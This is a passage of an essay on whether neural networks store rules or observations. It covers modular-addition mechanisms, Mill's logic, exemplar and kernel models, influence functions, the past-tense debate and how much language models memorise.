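A pizza network starts with the same circles but takes the point midway between a and b. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of 2 and 6, which have the same sum, lies on the same line through the centre of the circle, but on the opposite side. Every sum has its own line, and the areas nearest to each line are like slices of a pizza. The network finds the sum by identifying which slice contains the midpoint. This requires only addition and absolute values, and units that turn negative totals into zero can easily compute absolute values.

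The resulting scores are |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor does not depend on c, so it can't change which answer scores highest, but it shrinks all the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle. In the example, the first factor is 0.62 for 3 and 5 and 0.22 for 2 and 6.

If a and b are exactly opposite each other, the factor is zero. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the network can't use that circle to tell the two pairs apart. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network needs other circles on which they lie closer together. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, compared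 with 100 per cent for a clock network with three circles.

Changing the attention also changed which method the networks tended to use. Networks with constant attention, in which every position gets the same attention weight, tended to use the pizza method, while networks with ordinary learned attention tended to use the clock. Some networks with attention between these two settings seemed to use both methods.

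Zhong and colleagues also found that, of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only about 34 per cent had embeddings that passed a strict test for being circular. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, but the team left the details for later work. Much of what researchers know about how networks add therefore comes from the networks whose methods were easiest to recognise.

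### One algorithm or several

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. They compared hundreds of trained networks, studying all the units that share a frequency together. At the input to the MLP, they found the pizza's disc of midpoints in networks with constant attention and with learned attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

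If so, the network first combines its inputs in a way that is closer to adding points than to multiplying coordinates, contrary to Nanda and colleagues' account. But the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared did differ in their outputs. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in the pizza network, and much less in the clock network. The disagreement is partly about how much two networks must differ before they count as using different algorithms.

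McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that both methods are versions of a more general algorithm that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

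113 is prime, so it has no factors to use in this way, but a wave can act as an approximate remainder. The wave with k = 14 gives high scores to the right answer and to the numbers 8 and 16 steps away from it, which narrows the answer down to a group. A wave with another frequency narrows it down to a different group, and the right answer is in both. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fit this well. With a modulus of 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

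This unification is plausible, but it succeeds partly by leaving open how a network computes its waves, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues also do not know why.

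The network that adds modulo 23 is of the first kind, with all 11 possible frequencies spread over 512 units. He and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this network, the waves add up to something close to a table entry, with a tall peak at the right answer and a flat background, except for two false peaks half as high at a + a and b + b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the main peak would be at 1 and the false ones at 6 and 3. He and colleagues compare the units to voters who are each biased in a different way, so that most of their errors cancel out.

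They also explain how each unit gets its frequency. A unit's random starting weights contain all the frequencies, and the one that begins with the best combination of size and alignment grows fastest and comes to dominate. So the particular circles depend on chance in the starting weights. Gradient descent need not discover waves just because they can represent addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proposes that statistics of the training data lead it to them.

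A method can also look disorderly because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use waves of every frequency, and some researchers concluded that their method was less interpretable than that of networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the disorder disappears when the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying two of these numbers amounts to adding their exponents, so 2 × 4 is 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1 again. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding exponents. So when researchers fail to find a rule in a network, that is weak evidence that it has none.

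### Whether one mechanism produces all the answers

Shared embeddings are not enough for the addition network to pass Davies's common-cause test. The network uses the same list of numbers for 55 in every pair that includes it, but so would a network that had memorised the whole table. Whether the network passes depends on how it combines the two numbers being added.

The addition network uses the same waves with the same coefficients to score every pair, whether or not the pair was in the training set, and no part of the mechanism is specific to a single pair such as 55 + 71. Without these waves, the network does worse than chance. The mechanism meets the definition of a stored rule and is perhaps the best-documented example of one.

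The mechanism consists of five similar calculations running side by side. If they are clocks, each one handles every pair equally well, and having several only makes the answer more reliable. If they are pizzas, each contributes very little for pairs whose numbers lie nearly opposite each other on its circle, so those pairs depend more on the other calculations. All 12,769 answers would still have a common cause, but each circle's share in it would vary from pair to pair.

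The network uses a procedure with angles that gives the same answers as the textbook rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, but it does not contain that rule. Quine asked what evidence could show that one of two equivalent grammars guides a speaker. For these networks, researchers have evidence of the right kind in the weights, the activity and the effects of ablation, but they still disagree about whether it favours the clock or the pizza algorithm.

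A network can also use a mechanism like this as one step in a larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that receives values for some variables and must then add two of them. Its attention layers find the values and pass them to an MLP that does the modular addition. The MLP can therefore add numbers that are given indirectly, as the values of variables, which a table of whole questions and answers could not do.

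The conditions were unusually favourable to learning a rule. Nanda and colleagues' network had one small task in which one law covered every case, and it was trained on almost a third of all cases, with weight decay throughout. A language model has countless tasks, many of which have no such law, and how language models do arithmetic is a separate question. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task.

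The closed table also limits what we can conclude from the network's success. The network has no input for 113 or 200, so nobody can test whether it would handle larger numbers correctly. If the researchers chose the training pairs at random, almost every held-out pair had close neighbours in the training set. Leaving out a solid block of pairs is a harder test, and a network's accuracy can drop inside the block, which is surprising if a single rule covers every pair.

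## Stored observations: from Mill to kernels

The addition network learned from particular sums, without being given a general statement about remainders. John Stuart Mill thought that human knowledge also begins with particular cases, and that we often reason from old cases to new ones without any general statement in between. Psychologists later found a formula for such reasoning, and a very similar one can be derived from gradient descent.

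### Mill on reasoning from cases

Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, began with a puzzle about this argument: all men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, so the Duke of Wellington is mortal. The Duke was still alive when Mill wrote, so nobody had observed his death. But anyone who doubts that the Duke is mortal should also doubt that all men are, because he is one of them. The first premise therefore can't prove the conclusion without assuming it.

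Mill's solution was that the evidence for the Duke's mortality is the deaths of John, Thomas and everybody else who lived long ago. If those deaths are enough to show that all men are mortal, they are enough to show that the Duke is, so the general statement adds no evidence. Mill compared it to an entry in a notebook, which can remind us of something we know but is not how we came to know it.

Mill concluded that "All inference is from particulars to particulars". In his view, a general proposition records inferences already made and provides a short formula for making more, and we draw new conclusions according to the formula, not from it.

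Mill also claimed that people often reason from past cases without forming a general principle. A child who has burnt a finger avoids the next candle without ever having thought that fire burns. Mill also told of a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful. The manufacturer wanted to convert the handfuls into weights to discover the principle behind his method, but the dyer couldn't help because he had never formed one.

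Mill still valued general statements as a check. A Roman who had lived under several good emperors might have expected Commodus to be just too. If he had asked whether all Roman emperors were just, he would have remembered Nero.

The claim about evidence can hold without the claim about minds. *Mill on logic* (Godden, 2017) stresses the first. On Godden's reading, general claims have no independent role in Mill's logic. They do not even license an inference, because the authority for it comes from the cases. Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle later gave general statements that licensing role. Mill also allowed that a reasoner may have forgotten the cases and kept only a record of how to recognise new ones to which the inference applies. The reasoner's evidence then came from observations that he or she no longer has.

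The same distinction matters for networks. Mill's claim about evidence easily fits the addition network, because the training pairs were its only evidence about sums. But this doesn't show whether the network keeps any trace of those pairs and uses it.

Some general knowledge comes from general statements rather than from cases. Godden reports an objection by Geoffrey Scarre, who imagines someone reading in a statute that all UK citizens over 18 can vote, and inferring that Jim can. Mill had considered laws and the word of authorities, and said that we apply them by interpreting what the lawmaker or authority meant. The point affects language models more than the addition network, because their training text includes statutes, textbooks and recipes. Each document is a single training case, but it may state a general rule.

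### Which likeness counts

Mill thought all reasoning shares one pattern. Certain individuals have some attribute, a new individual resembles them in certain other attributes, and so we infer that it has the first attribute too. The difficulty is that everything resembles everything else in some way. A candle flame resembles a daffodil in being yellow, but the burnt child avoids only other flames and still picks daffodils.

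The standard objection to Mill is that choosing the relevant likeness already requires something general. The child must connect being burnt with flames rather than with yellow things, and that connection isn't a memory of any one occasion. Mill accepted part of this, saying that calling Socrates a man specifies the respects in which he resembles the people who have died, and that if we may draw the conclusion about him, we may draw it about everyone who resembles them in the same respects.

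Mill's contemporary William Whewell thought that the mind has to add a unifying idea to the facts, much as loose pearls need a string. According to Godden, Mill replied that when we group facts correctly, our idea copies something in the facts. This reply may explain why a good grouping works, but not how a reasoner finds it.

The objection seems right that reasoning from cases needs something general. But this could be a measure of similarity on which flames are alike whatever their colour. It need not be a general statement, or anything the reasoner can state.

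### Exemplar models

Robert Nosofsky put such a measure into an exact theory of how people classify things, the generalized context model (1986), which extended earlier work by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer. It is an exemplar model, meaning that it classifies a new case by its total similarity to remembered cases, or exemplars. The model has three steps:

1. The distance between the new case x and a remembered case y is d(x, y) = Σ_k w_k |x_k − y_k|, where k runs over the features and w_k is the attention paid to feature k. (Another version uses straight-line distance.)
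2. Their similarity is s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y)), which is 1 for identical cases and falls quickly with distance. The constant c sets how quickly.
3. The probability of putting x in category A is the total similarity of x to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to all remembered cases.

Suppose someone remembers four berries and has scored each for redness and size. Two were edible, with scores of (1, 1) and (1, 2), and two were poisonous, with scores of (3, 4) and (3, 5). A new berry scores (1, 4), so it has the redness of the edible ones and the size of a poisonous one. With c = 1, the model gives these results:

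| Attention to redness | Attention to size | Similarity to edible berries | Similarity to poisonous berries | Probability of "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 17% |

The memories are the same in every row. Only the attention weights differ, and changing them reverses the answer. The weights are general, since they apply to every berry, and they do the job that Mill's critics said required something general. But they don't state which berries are poisonous, and they couldn't classify any berry without the remembered cases.

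Nosofsky tested the model with semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. He worked out how similar the figures looked from how often people confused one with another, then predicted how the same people would sort them into categories. The predictions were accurate if he assumed that people shifted their attention to the features that mattered for each sorting task.

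Exemplar models' success in predicting people's answers does not prove that people classify by consulting exemplars. In 1994 Nosofsky and two colleagues published a model in which people learn simple rules and remember occasional exceptions, and it accounted for much of the data that had supported exemplar models.

### A sum over training cases

In machine learning, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs in this way is called a kernel, written K(x, x′). A kernel machine's output for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, plus a constant, f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b. It resembles an exemplar model, except that its coefficients a_i can be negative, so similarity to a training case can lower the output.

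Neural networks don't look like kernel machines, since they have layers of weights and no list of cases. But gradient descent produces a sum of the same kind, and the derivation is short. Let f(x) be a network's answer to x, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, the list of numbers showing how much the answer would change if each weight went up slightly. If the loss is half the squared error, added up over the training cases, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

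Δw = η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇f(x_i)

where y_i is the right answer for case i and η is the step size. When the step is small, the answer to any input x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δw, so

Δf(x) ≈ η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i), with K(x, x_i) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x_i).

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. K, the tangent kernel, is large when the answers to x and x_i depend on the same weights in the same way. Each training case therefore changes the answer to x by its remaining error multiplied by its similarity to x.

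A model with two weights makes this easy to check. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0, and train it for one step of size 0.1 on the input (1, 2), whose right answer is 1. The weights become 0.1 and 0.2, so the answer to the new input (2, 1) rises from 0 to 0.4. In this model the gradient is simply the input, so K = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the formula gives the same change: 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4. (One can describe a linear model like this equally well by its weights or by its sum over cases.)

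Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up these changes over the whole of training, in the limit of very small steps. The result is

f(x) = b(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) K_path(x, x_i)

where b(x) is the untrained network's answer. The path kernel K_path adds up the tangent kernel at all the weight settings the network passes through. The coefficient a_i(x) is the average error on case i during training, with more weight on the moments when x and x_i were more similar.

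Domingos concluded from this that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and he doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data. He also thought the result explains why networks, like kernel machines, often do badly on inputs far from their training examples. However, inputs can be far apart and still count as close if their gradients are similar, as Domingos noted of the peaks of a sine wave. Two pairs of numbers with equal sums could be close for the addition network for the same reason.

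In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) proved a version of the result for the finite steps used in real training, with an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. They also tested the idea on small networks. The networks solved simple tasks perfectly, and the kernel helped to explain their answers. In a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on inputs too different from their training examples, as Domingos would expect.

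### Why the sum is not recall

In an ordinary kernel machine, a training case has the same coefficient for every input, but in Domingos's formula the coefficient depends on the input x. Suppose that early in training the error on some case is +1, and its similarity is 3 to input A and 1 to input B. Later the error is −1 and the similarities are 1 and 3. The coefficient is the average error weighted by similarity, which is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for A and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for B. The same training case therefore raises the output for A and lowers it for B.

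Domingos acknowledged this and replied that the coefficients still play much the same role as in other kernel machines, with larger ones for the examples that mattered more during training. He also noted that putting the error into the kernel instead makes every coefficient the same. But this moves the problem into the kernel, which then depends on how wrong the network was about each case and is no longer a plain measure of similarity. Courtois and colleagues find the changing coefficients hard to interpret. They suggest a more modest reading, in which the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, though the finished network is not.

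The kernel changes during training too. But Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that in extremely wide networks, set up in a certain way, the tangent kernel hardly changes. Such a network really is a kernel machine, with a similarity measure that was fixed before it saw any data. It would learn modular addition poorly, because the numbers are still unrelated symbols and the kernel can compare two pairs only by whether they have numbers in common. Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) proved that a model limited to such a kernel needs a fixed fraction of all possible pairs to do well, however large the modulus, while networks whose kernel can change may need a much smaller fraction. What the addition network learned about sums in general must therefore include a change in what it treats as similar.

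A more basic objection is that the finished network doesn't compute Domingos's sum. That would require all the training cases and the weights at every stage of training, but the network has only its final weights. Domingos replies that the weights store all the examples together and match a new input with all of them at once. But a total doesn't generally preserve its parts. The average height of a class depends on every pupil, yet nobody can work out one pupil's height from it. A network may retain usable traces of some cases, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

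The theorem also applies too widely to decide between a rule and stored observations. Domingos proved it for plain gradient descent and left open whether it extends to refinements like the one Nanda and colleagues used. If it does, the addition network would be approximately a kernel machine, but its waves would still be a single mechanism that produces every answer. The sum over cases would also leave out part of the explanation, because Domingos shows that a penalty on large weights, such as the weight decay that the addition network needed, enters through b(x), outside that sum.

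### Influence functions

The kernel formula suggests the useful practical question of how much a particular answer depends on a particular training case. One could remove the case and train the network again, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

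Suppose training has found weights that minimise the average loss, and then one case z gets a little extra weight ε in that average. The rate at which the answer to x changes as ε grows is

influence of z on f(x) = −∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Apart from H⁻¹, this is the same comparison of gradients as in the tangent kernel, made only at the final weights. H⁻¹ reduces the influence of z where the other training cases hold the weights firmly in place.

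In the simplest example, a model has one weight, its estimate of a typical value, and is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with half the squared error as the loss. The best weight is their mean, 5. H is 1, and the influence of the 9 is 9 − 5 = 4. Removing the 9 means lowering its weight by a third, so the predicted new mean is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the method scales up the effect of a small change to predict the effect of a large one. Networks add further errors, since training rarely ends at an exact minimum and H is far too large to calculate in full.

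Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) found a workable approximation of H⁻¹ and applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They took a model's answer and looked for the training passages that had most increased its probability. A few passages had much more influence than the rest, but influence was generally spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not typically reciting a handful of sources.

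The influential passages also varied with model size. For the smallest model, with 810 million weights, they often shared only words or phrases with the question. For the largest, they were more often related to it in theme or reasoning, and English passages had more influence on answers in other languages. In terms of the exemplar model, larger models seem to give weight to different features. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned the same two things as the question in the opposite order.

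Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) asked models with 7 and 35 billion weights to answer 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then used influence functions to rank five million training documents by their influence on each answer.

The answer appeared among the most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the reasoning questions it hardly ever did, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. The influential documents for those questions tended instead to show a procedure, such as the formula for a slope or computer code that calculates one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions depended on different documents.

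Ruis and colleagues' results are better evidence of what the models learned from than of what form the learning took. The shared influence across questions gives real support to the idea that the models apply rules to sums, since a common mechanism would produce it. But an exemplar model with many similar cases would also show influence spread over many documents. The evidence that the models look up facts is weaker, because a document can influence an answer without the model keeping any record of it, as a training pair could by helping to build the addition network's waves.

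Tyler Chang and colleagues (2025) traced facts in a language model with 8 billion weights and found that the training passages with the most influence on an answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. An ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated it. The influential passages were more likely to state the fact when models were larger or had trained for longer. If models simply retrieved a stored copy of the relevant sentence, one would expect the influential passages to state the fact more often, even in smaller or less trained models.

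Influence can also cross subjects. Siqi Kou and colleagues (2025) reported that difficult mathematics problems in the training data improved a model's programming as well as its mathematics. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues (2025) found that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and even reverse as a network passes through stages of learning. Their results suggest that the changing coefficients in Domingos's formula matter, because what a training case contributes depends on what the network has already learned.

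### Similarity in a learned space

Both the kernel and the influence results depend on a measure of similarity that training has shaped. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* gives a philosophical account of how a network could acquire such a measure, and begins with an older version of the objection to Mill.

John Locke said that the general idea of a triangle must cover triangles of every shape, although no triangle can have all those shapes at once. George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume proposed that we instead think of particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. Buckner objects that we would then need to know which features of our sample triangles to ignore, and whether the sample was varied enough. Hume admitted that he could not explain how the mind finds suitable examples, and attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

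Buckner thinks that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images, show how to do without the magic. He calls their method transformational abstraction. The network changes its representation of an image layer by layer, and each version is less affected by nuisance variation, such as the position, size or angle of a chair in a photograph.

Filtering and pooling, repeated over many layers, largely explain how two photographs of chairs with few pixels in common can have similar representations. A filter checks for the same small pattern, such as an edge, at every place in the image. Pooling then combines the results from neighbouring places, often by keeping only the highest. If the filter's results at four neighbouring places are 0, 0, 9 and 0 for one image and 9, 0, 0 and 0 for another, keeping the highest gives 9 for both and removes the difference in position.

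Buckner's account explains well how a system can select the relevant likeness without a stated principle. But it also weakens the case for stored observations, because it is compatible with a network that compares cases but does not require one. The layers treat every image in the same way, so they are a common cause of the network's answers about chairs. Once they have brought all the chairs close together in the learned space, a simple boundary may be enough to classify a new one, without the network storing any particular chair.

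Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) built a language model that definitely compares cases. They gave a trained model a store of over 100 million entries, one for each position in its training text. Each entry paired the model's internal representation of the preceding words with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system combined the model's usual prediction with the words that had followed the most similar stored contexts. This improved its predictions without further training, even though the model had already learned from all the stored text. So the model's learned measure of similarity was good enough to make past cases useful, but the model had not made full use of them through its weights alone.

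### Laws from variation

Contrary to Domingos, Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that language models infer general laws from their training text. They do this through what he calls variational induction, which means varying the circumstances of something and seeing which changes make a difference. Mill's work thus lends support to both sides, because variational induction descends in part from his method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing cases that are alike except in one circumstance.

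A model might continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the continuation to "Rome", so the country is a difference maker. Adding "As everyone knows" at the beginning doesn't change the continuation, so those words are indifference makers. Pietsch holds that training identifies both kinds of token if the text is varied enough. The trained model then amounts to a vast collection of probabilistic laws, each relating a combination of tokens in certain positions to the probabilities of the next token.

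Variation in the training text matters. If "France" appeared only in sentences that also contained "As everyone knows", nothing in the text would show which of the two made the difference. A model also has to treat many sequences alike, because it cannot store a separate entry for every possible one. Pietsch gives GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and over 100 trillion of three. Even GPT-3, a much larger model, has only 175 billion weights.

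But a kernel also treats sequences alike, and Pietsch himself describes prediction as comparing the given tokens with an abstract representation of the training text. Unless there is evidence that his laws correspond to mechanisms in a model, they might only fit its behaviour, in Quine's sense, and not guide it. The laws might also be very narrow. A law that leads from "France" to "Paris" in every sentence about capitals applies to only one country, even though it covers an enormous number of sequences.

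## Exceptions and facts that must be memorised

No general rule gives "Paris" as the capital of France or "went" as the past tense of "go", so a network that gets such cases right must have learned each one separately. But English does have a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", and speakers apply it to verbs they have never heard before. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether a single mechanism can handle both the rule and the exceptions.

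### The past tense

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that turned the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. It had one layer of adjustable weights and no part reserved for rules or exceptions. They trained it on 10 common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. The network first got the irregular verbs right, then began to treat some of them as regular, and later got them right again. Children also tend to say "went", then sometimes "goed", and then "went" again. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child can behave as if following a rule without having one.

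Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique. They pointed out that the network's errors began when its inventors suddenly gave it hundreds of regular verbs, which doesn't happen to children. It also did badly on some new verbs, and produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because its only input was sound, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung".

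Pinker and Prince argued that people form the English past tense using both a stored rule and stored observations, a theory Pinker later called "words and rules". The rule adds "-ed" to any verb unless memory supplies an irregular form, which blocks the rule. Children say "goed" when they can't recall "went". Memory works partly by similarity, so people asked for the past tense of the made-up verb "spling" sometimes suggest "splang".

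In a 2002 exchange with Pinker and Michael Ullman, McClelland and Karalyn Patterson stressed that many irregular verbs are partly regular. "Kept" and "slept" change their vowel but end in the same sound as "jumped", and they argued that a theory with two separate mechanisms has trouble explaining why. Pinker and Ullman replied that some patients with brain damage have more trouble with irregular verbs and others with regular ones. But Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg had already produced a similar contrast in a single network in 1999, by damaging either the part that represented meaning or the part that represented sound. As in Davies's example of the failing nutrients, the pattern of loss doesn't settle how the system stores what it has learned.

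Newer networks avoid many of the original faults. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed in 2018 that a modern network learns regular and irregular verbs almost perfectly. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that an older rule-based model matched people's answers for made-up verbs better than this network did. So one network can learn both kinds of verb, but whether people learn them in the same way is still disputed. Training could also produce two mechanisms within one network, with a rule in one part and a memory for exceptions in another.

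### A task made of rules and facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce the problem to a task simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. The rule is a fixed list of weights w⋆, called the teacher, which the learner never sees. For a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases, the label is the sign of w⋆·x. For the remaining fraction ε, a coin toss decides the label, and these cases are the "facts". The learner has to do well on two measures:

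- The generalisation error is the probability of disagreeing with the teacher about a new input.
- The memorisation error is the share of the coin-toss labels that the learner gets wrong when it sees those training inputs again.

A learner with the teacher's exact weights would have a generalisation error of 0 but would get about half of the facts wrong. A lookup table would get all the facts right but could only guess on new inputs.

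Nothing in the training data marks a case as a fact. Half of the coin tosses agree with the teacher by chance, so with ε = 0.2 the learner sees data in which 10 per cent of the labels break the rule. Data from a teacher who made random mistakes 10 per cent of the time would look the same. Statisticians call such mistakes label noise, and a good learner ignores them. The coin-toss cases count as facts only because the researchers keep a list of them and check whether the learner remembers them. Similarly, a single occurrence of "went" as the past tense of "go" could be an exception to learn or a slip to ignore. Real text usually repeats its exceptions more often than its slips, which helps a learner tell them apart, but the coin-toss model leaves out this repetition.

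### How one learner can do both

The simplest learner, like the teacher, has one weight for each of the d numbers. It can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. Regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on large weights, only changes which of the two it does badly. With almost no penalty, it memorises as many facts as it can, but this distorts its version of the rule. With a moderate penalty, it learns its best version of the rule but memorises fewer facts.

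Spare capacity changes this. Farné and colleagues studied kernel machines, which correspond to extremely wide networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. Their kernels measure the similarity of two inputs by ρ = x·x′/d. When d is large, ρ is close to 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. Only two properties of the kernel K(ρ) then affect the errors:

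μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

Suppose both coefficients in the kernel K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ² are 1 and d is 10,000, so that ρ is typically about 0.01 in size for two different inputs. The first term contributes 0.01 and the second only 0.0001. When the learner sees a training input again, each term contributes 1. The first term lets every training case slightly affect every answer, and over thousands of cases these effects add up to an estimate of the rule. The second term has almost no effect except on an exact match, so the learner can use it to store one label without disturbing the others.

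The kernel machine is an unusually clear mixture of a rule and stored observations. The first term's contributions add up to a single list of weights that applies to every input, which is an approximate stored rule. The second term acts as a set of stored observations. Both terms belong to one formula, and training adjusts them together.

How well the mixture works depends on the balance between the two terms and on λ. If the loss is the squared error, the penalty that gives the best version of the rule is

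λ = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or practically zero if this is negative. With ε = 0.1 and μ₁² = 1, the formula gives λ = 0.94 − μ⋆², and three kernels compare as follows:

| μ⋆² | Best penalty for the rule | Rule | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | As good as these kernels allow | Some lost |
| 0.94 | Almost 0 | As good as these kernels allow | All remembered |
| 2 | Almost 0 | Worse | All remembered |

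The formula suggests that the penalty and the second term are substitutes, since either can keep the coin tosses from distorting the rule. The penalty does this by leaving the coin tosses partly unlearned, and the second term does it by storing them elsewhere. If half the labels are facts, the best μ⋆² rises from 0.94 to 5.28 times μ₁².

With the hinge loss, kernels that remember every fact don't learn the rule quite as well as the best kernel that forgets some. A network must also be wide enough to remember all the facts. With squared error, four times as much data only halves the generalisation error in the long run, whereas the best possible learner of the rule would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match that learner and also remember the facts.

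### Cats, dogs and random cars

Farné and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The facts were pictures of cars, each with a random label. Kernel machines showed a similar trade-off between the rule and the facts, but two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ gave different results, whereas in the simplified theory their results would be the same.

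The researchers then let networks learn their own representations from 6,144 pictures, 1,228 of them cars. They trained each network without a penalty, froze everything except the final layer, and refitted that layer with many different penalties. This showed whether the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs could still label the cars correctly.

When the frozen layers had random weights, the final layer that best classified cats and dogs failed to memorise a substantial fraction of the cars. In a trained two-layer network, the best final layer classified cats and dogs more accurately and memorised more of the cars. In a trained four-layer network, it was more accurate still on cats and dogs and memorised every car. Training had produced a representation that let a simple final layer use the rule and the facts together. Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't explain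 how this happens or prove that depth alone is responsible.

The cars also made the task easier because they look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can readily separate the exceptions from the cases that follow the rule. By contrast, nothing about the sound of the verb "go" marks it as an exception. A harder test would give random labels to some of the cats.

Farné and colleagues report that the idea for the model came out of a conversation with ChatGPT, which attributed similar work to a 2022 paper by three real researchers. The paper doesn't exist. The names and topic were plausible, so the answer fitted the general pattern of a reference, but whether a particular paper exists is a fact that can't be inferred from that pattern.

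### How much a language model can memorise

To measure memorisation in a language model, researchers have to separate it from what the model can work out. If a model correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?", it may have memorised the answer or calculated it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. It measures memorisation as the number of bits saved by encoding a training item with both models instead of the reference model alone. An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1/1,024 (10 bits) and the trained model gives it 1/4 (2 bits), the trained model has memorised 8 bits of the sentence.

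They first trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. This limit was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorisation.

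These figures are lower bounds, because models trained with a better method might store more. They come from models with at most about 20 million weights, and they depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on transformers that learned random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge.

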